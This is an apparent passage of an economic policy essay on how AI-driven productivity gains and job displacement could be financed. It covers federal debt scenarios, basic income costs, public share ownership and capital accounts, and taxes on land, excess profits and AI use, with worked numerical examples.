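Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would affect the American federal budget if Congress changed nothing. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of national output in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. The four scenarios add further effects of AI to that forecast:

| Extra productivity growth a year | Workers displaced | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
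|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | About 126% |
| 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the two above it but leaves the same debt, because the United States taxes income from capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about 15% of the new capital income, while households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in tax. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81% of output.

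In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower than in the official forecast, but 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Over the long run, Congress has usually kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes in line with output. If it did so again, much of the gain would disappear.

Large transfers become much easier if AI makes the economy grow enormously. Chen considers a household whose share of all consumption falls from 70% to 3.5% while output rises tenfold, so it consumes half as much as before. The government taxes AI owners' consumption at 30% and wastes 27% of the money it raises.

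1. After the leap, AI owners have 96.5% of an output of 10, which is 9.65.
2. The tax takes 30% of that, and 73% of the revenue reaches the household, which therefore receives 2.11.
3. The household originally consumed 0.7, so the transfer is worth three times its old consumption. Together with the half it still has, it consumes 3.5 times as much as before.

In this example, a tax of less than 4% would be enough to restore the household's old standard of living. The conclusion depends heavily on growth. The same formula gives very different results for the same 30% tax when output grows less:

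| Output after AI | Household's share of output | Consumption without a transfer | Consumption with a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | Falls by 95% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% higher | Halves | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Unchanged | Halves | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The formula also assumes that owners would not respond to the tax by building less AI or moving abroad, either of which could make the tax fail.

Tenfold growth is only an assumption. In the fourth of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, output is 35% higher after 30 years. In Marinescu and Konrad Kording's model, even unlimited AI raises output only to a ceiling, because the economy still needs physical work that AI does not do. Andrey Fradkin, Empiricrafting's other host, points out that workers could lose their jobs years before AI has produced enough to pay for generous support.

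### Cash

A universal basic income would remove the need to decide whom AI has displaced, since everyone would receive the same regular payment. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion. That is about a sixth of national output and nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

In the fourth scenario, the output gains from AI could not soon fund a basic income. Output would be only 9% higher after ten years, so the basic income would cost more than the gain. After 30 years, a basic income that had kept pace with the rest of the economy would take almost half of the gain.

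Paying $15,000 a year only to displaced workers would cost far less. The 6% of workers displaced in that scenario are about 10 million people, so this would cost around $150 billion a year, or 0.5% of output. By year 30, taxing the new capital income at 25.9% instead of 15% would raise several times as much. But the government would have to identify the displaced workers, and those who kept their jobs at lower wages would get nothing.

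A partial basic income is a compromise, but it is worth more to workers than its size suggests. For the worker with a 10% chance of their income falling from 100 to 40, the risk is as bad as having a certain income of 87. If AI owners paid for a benefit of 20 in the bad state, the worker would have 60 there, and the equivalent certain income would rise to 93.8. A third of the payment needed to replace the whole loss therefore provides about half of the benefit, because extra income helps most when the worker has least. Unlike unemployment benefit, the payment also continues when the worker takes a job.

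Cash does not replace everything people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues report, 67% thought it would be mostly a bad thing if robots left most people without traditional jobs. When asked how people should get an income in that case, 39% chose a public job programme and 31% a basic income. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those with jobs would have worked temporarily for no pay.

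Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and older people, because the work needs little equipment and many families cannot afford enough care. They also consider earlier retirement, which could free jobs for others. Long-term unemployed Germans reported being much happier once they retired, probably because people don't expect pensioners to work.

### Shared ownership

Governments could also give people a share of the capital that gains from AI. A fund that held AI shares would grow when wages fell, so it would provide the hedge that most workers cannot afford to buy.

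Dynan and colleagues see several advantages to public share ownership over a tax. A later government would find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate. People may regard a dividend as their own income instead of a handout. Companies also work hard to reduce their tax bills but want to reward their shareholders, who would include the public.

The difficulty is acquiring the shares. If the government buys them with borrowed money, taxpayers are betting on the stock market. If it requires AI companies to hand over shares, it has to define an AI company and include unlisted firms, which held 19% of American corporate capital by one recent estimate, up from 8% in 2000. A fund that bought only today's listed companies would also miss firms founded later. A levy that every new company paid in shares would include those firms, but it would also discourage people from starting companies.

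A fund that earned 4% a year after inflation would need about $3.8 trillion to pay $15,000 a year to each of 10 million displaced workers. To pay the same amount to everyone in the United States, it would need more than $125 trillion, well above the value of all listed American companies.

The same calculation applies to individual accounts, each of which needs $375,000 to yield $15,000 a year at 4%. Anthropic wants the federal government to expand its new investment accounts for children to all working-age adults, and to let the accounts be funded with shares in AI companies. It concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. The proposal would also benefit Anthropic, since voters who owned AI shares would have a reason to oppose taxes that lowered the shares' price.

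*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes that governments help households save more, especially those with little capital. Where people already save a lot, they could withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early if the government declared a period of prolonged unemployment. A worker with $60,000 saved could take out $20,000, enough to replace a $60,000 annual wage for four months. This would help during a hard transition but would do little if the wage never recovered, and the money would come out of the worker's own pension.

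A recent model also suggests that wider ownership alone would achieve little. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares economies in which households own different shares of the profits from automation. The model includes a bad scenario, in which automation harms low-skilled workers and makes old equipment obsolete, and a good one, in which productivity is higher.

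| Economy | Average consumption |
|---|---|
| No automation | 1.246 |
| Bad scenario, households own none of the profits | 0.602 |
| Bad scenario, households own 60% | 0.611 |
| Good scenario, households own 45% | 1.474 |

Raising the ownership share from zero to 60% increases consumption by only 1.5%. The good and bad scenarios use the same 45% share, so ownership cannot explain the difference between them, although Bayraktar lists broader ownership among the conditions for a good outcome. Productivity, workers' chances of gaining skills and the cost of replacing equipment matter much more.

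Domestic ownership has such a small effect partly because profits from automation are only about 2% of output in the bad scenario. If AI profits were a third of output, sharing them would matter far more. The model also distributes profits according to existing wealth, so poor, low-skilled households gain almost nothing from higher domestic ownership, and their consumption falls by 17% even in the good scenario. Bayraktar does not test giving everyone an equal stake.

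### What to tax

A tax does least damage when it falls on something people cannot reduce or move, and land is the standard example of such a fixed factor. A land tax would reach the profits from AI if they end up with the owners of sites for data centres and power stations, as Benzell thinks possible, but it would miss most of them if they stay with the owners of models and chips.

Unusually high profits are the next best thing to tax. Suppose an AI company invests 100, needs to earn 8 to satisfy its investors, and actually earns 30. A 50% tax on the 22 above the required return leaves it with 19, so it still invests. But investors may have financed ten failures for this one success, and they might have financed fewer attempts if they had expected the tax.

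A tax on AI use would be easier to introduce but could do more harm. Korinek's main distinction in *Future tax policy* is between AI that people buy as a final service and AI that firms use to produce other things. If a hospital pays tax on the system that reads its scans, medical care becomes more expensive and the hospital may keep a slower method. A tax on an AI tutor that a family buys works like any other consumption tax and does not affect how firms produce things.

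Marinescu would begin with a small sales tax on all digital companies, partly to slow the spread of AI slightly, and move to a broader tax later. Sales to firms would then cause the problem Korinek describes. Benzell also doubts that a government could tell where a sale took place when customers can disguise their location. A general consumption tax with an allowance for ordinary spending would be harder to avoid. Dynan and colleagues note that it could still reach fortunes people had made from AI but not yet spent.

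### Workers in one country, profits in another

Each of these taxes depends on the workers and the profits being in the same country. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns that countries with leading AI companies may capture a disproportionate share of the value, while countries that depend on cheap labour or on money sent home by migrants struggle to adapt.

Suppose a million call-centre workers in one country each earn $6,000 a year serving foreign clients, who then replace them with AI from an American company. The workers' country loses $6 billion a year in wages and, at a tax rate of 15%, $900 million in revenue. A tax on digital services would recover none of this, because the buyer and the seller are both abroad. The country could tax the AI that its own residents use, but that market might be small, and the tax would fall on people who are already poorer.

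Many of these countries also have no system for making payments. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection. Building registers and payment systems is cheap compared with paying the benefits, and a government can do it before it knows whether AI will cause mass displacement.

A country could hedge by buying shares in foreign AI companies now. If the shares tripled in value when its workers lost their jobs, a $30 billion holding would gain enough to cover ten years of the lost wages. Few poor countries have that much to spare, and if AI disappointed and the shares fell, the government would find the loss hard to explain to voters.

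The remaining possibility is money from the countries where the profits arise. People who did not know where they would be born would insure against this risk, so Dworkin's method supports such transfers if it applies across borders. But because most of the leading AI companies are already known to be in the United States and China, those two countries have little reason to insure the others now, and no world government can tax them. Poorer countries can offer something in return, such as access to their markets, but the countries with the largest markets would get the most from this and those with only labour to sell would get the least.
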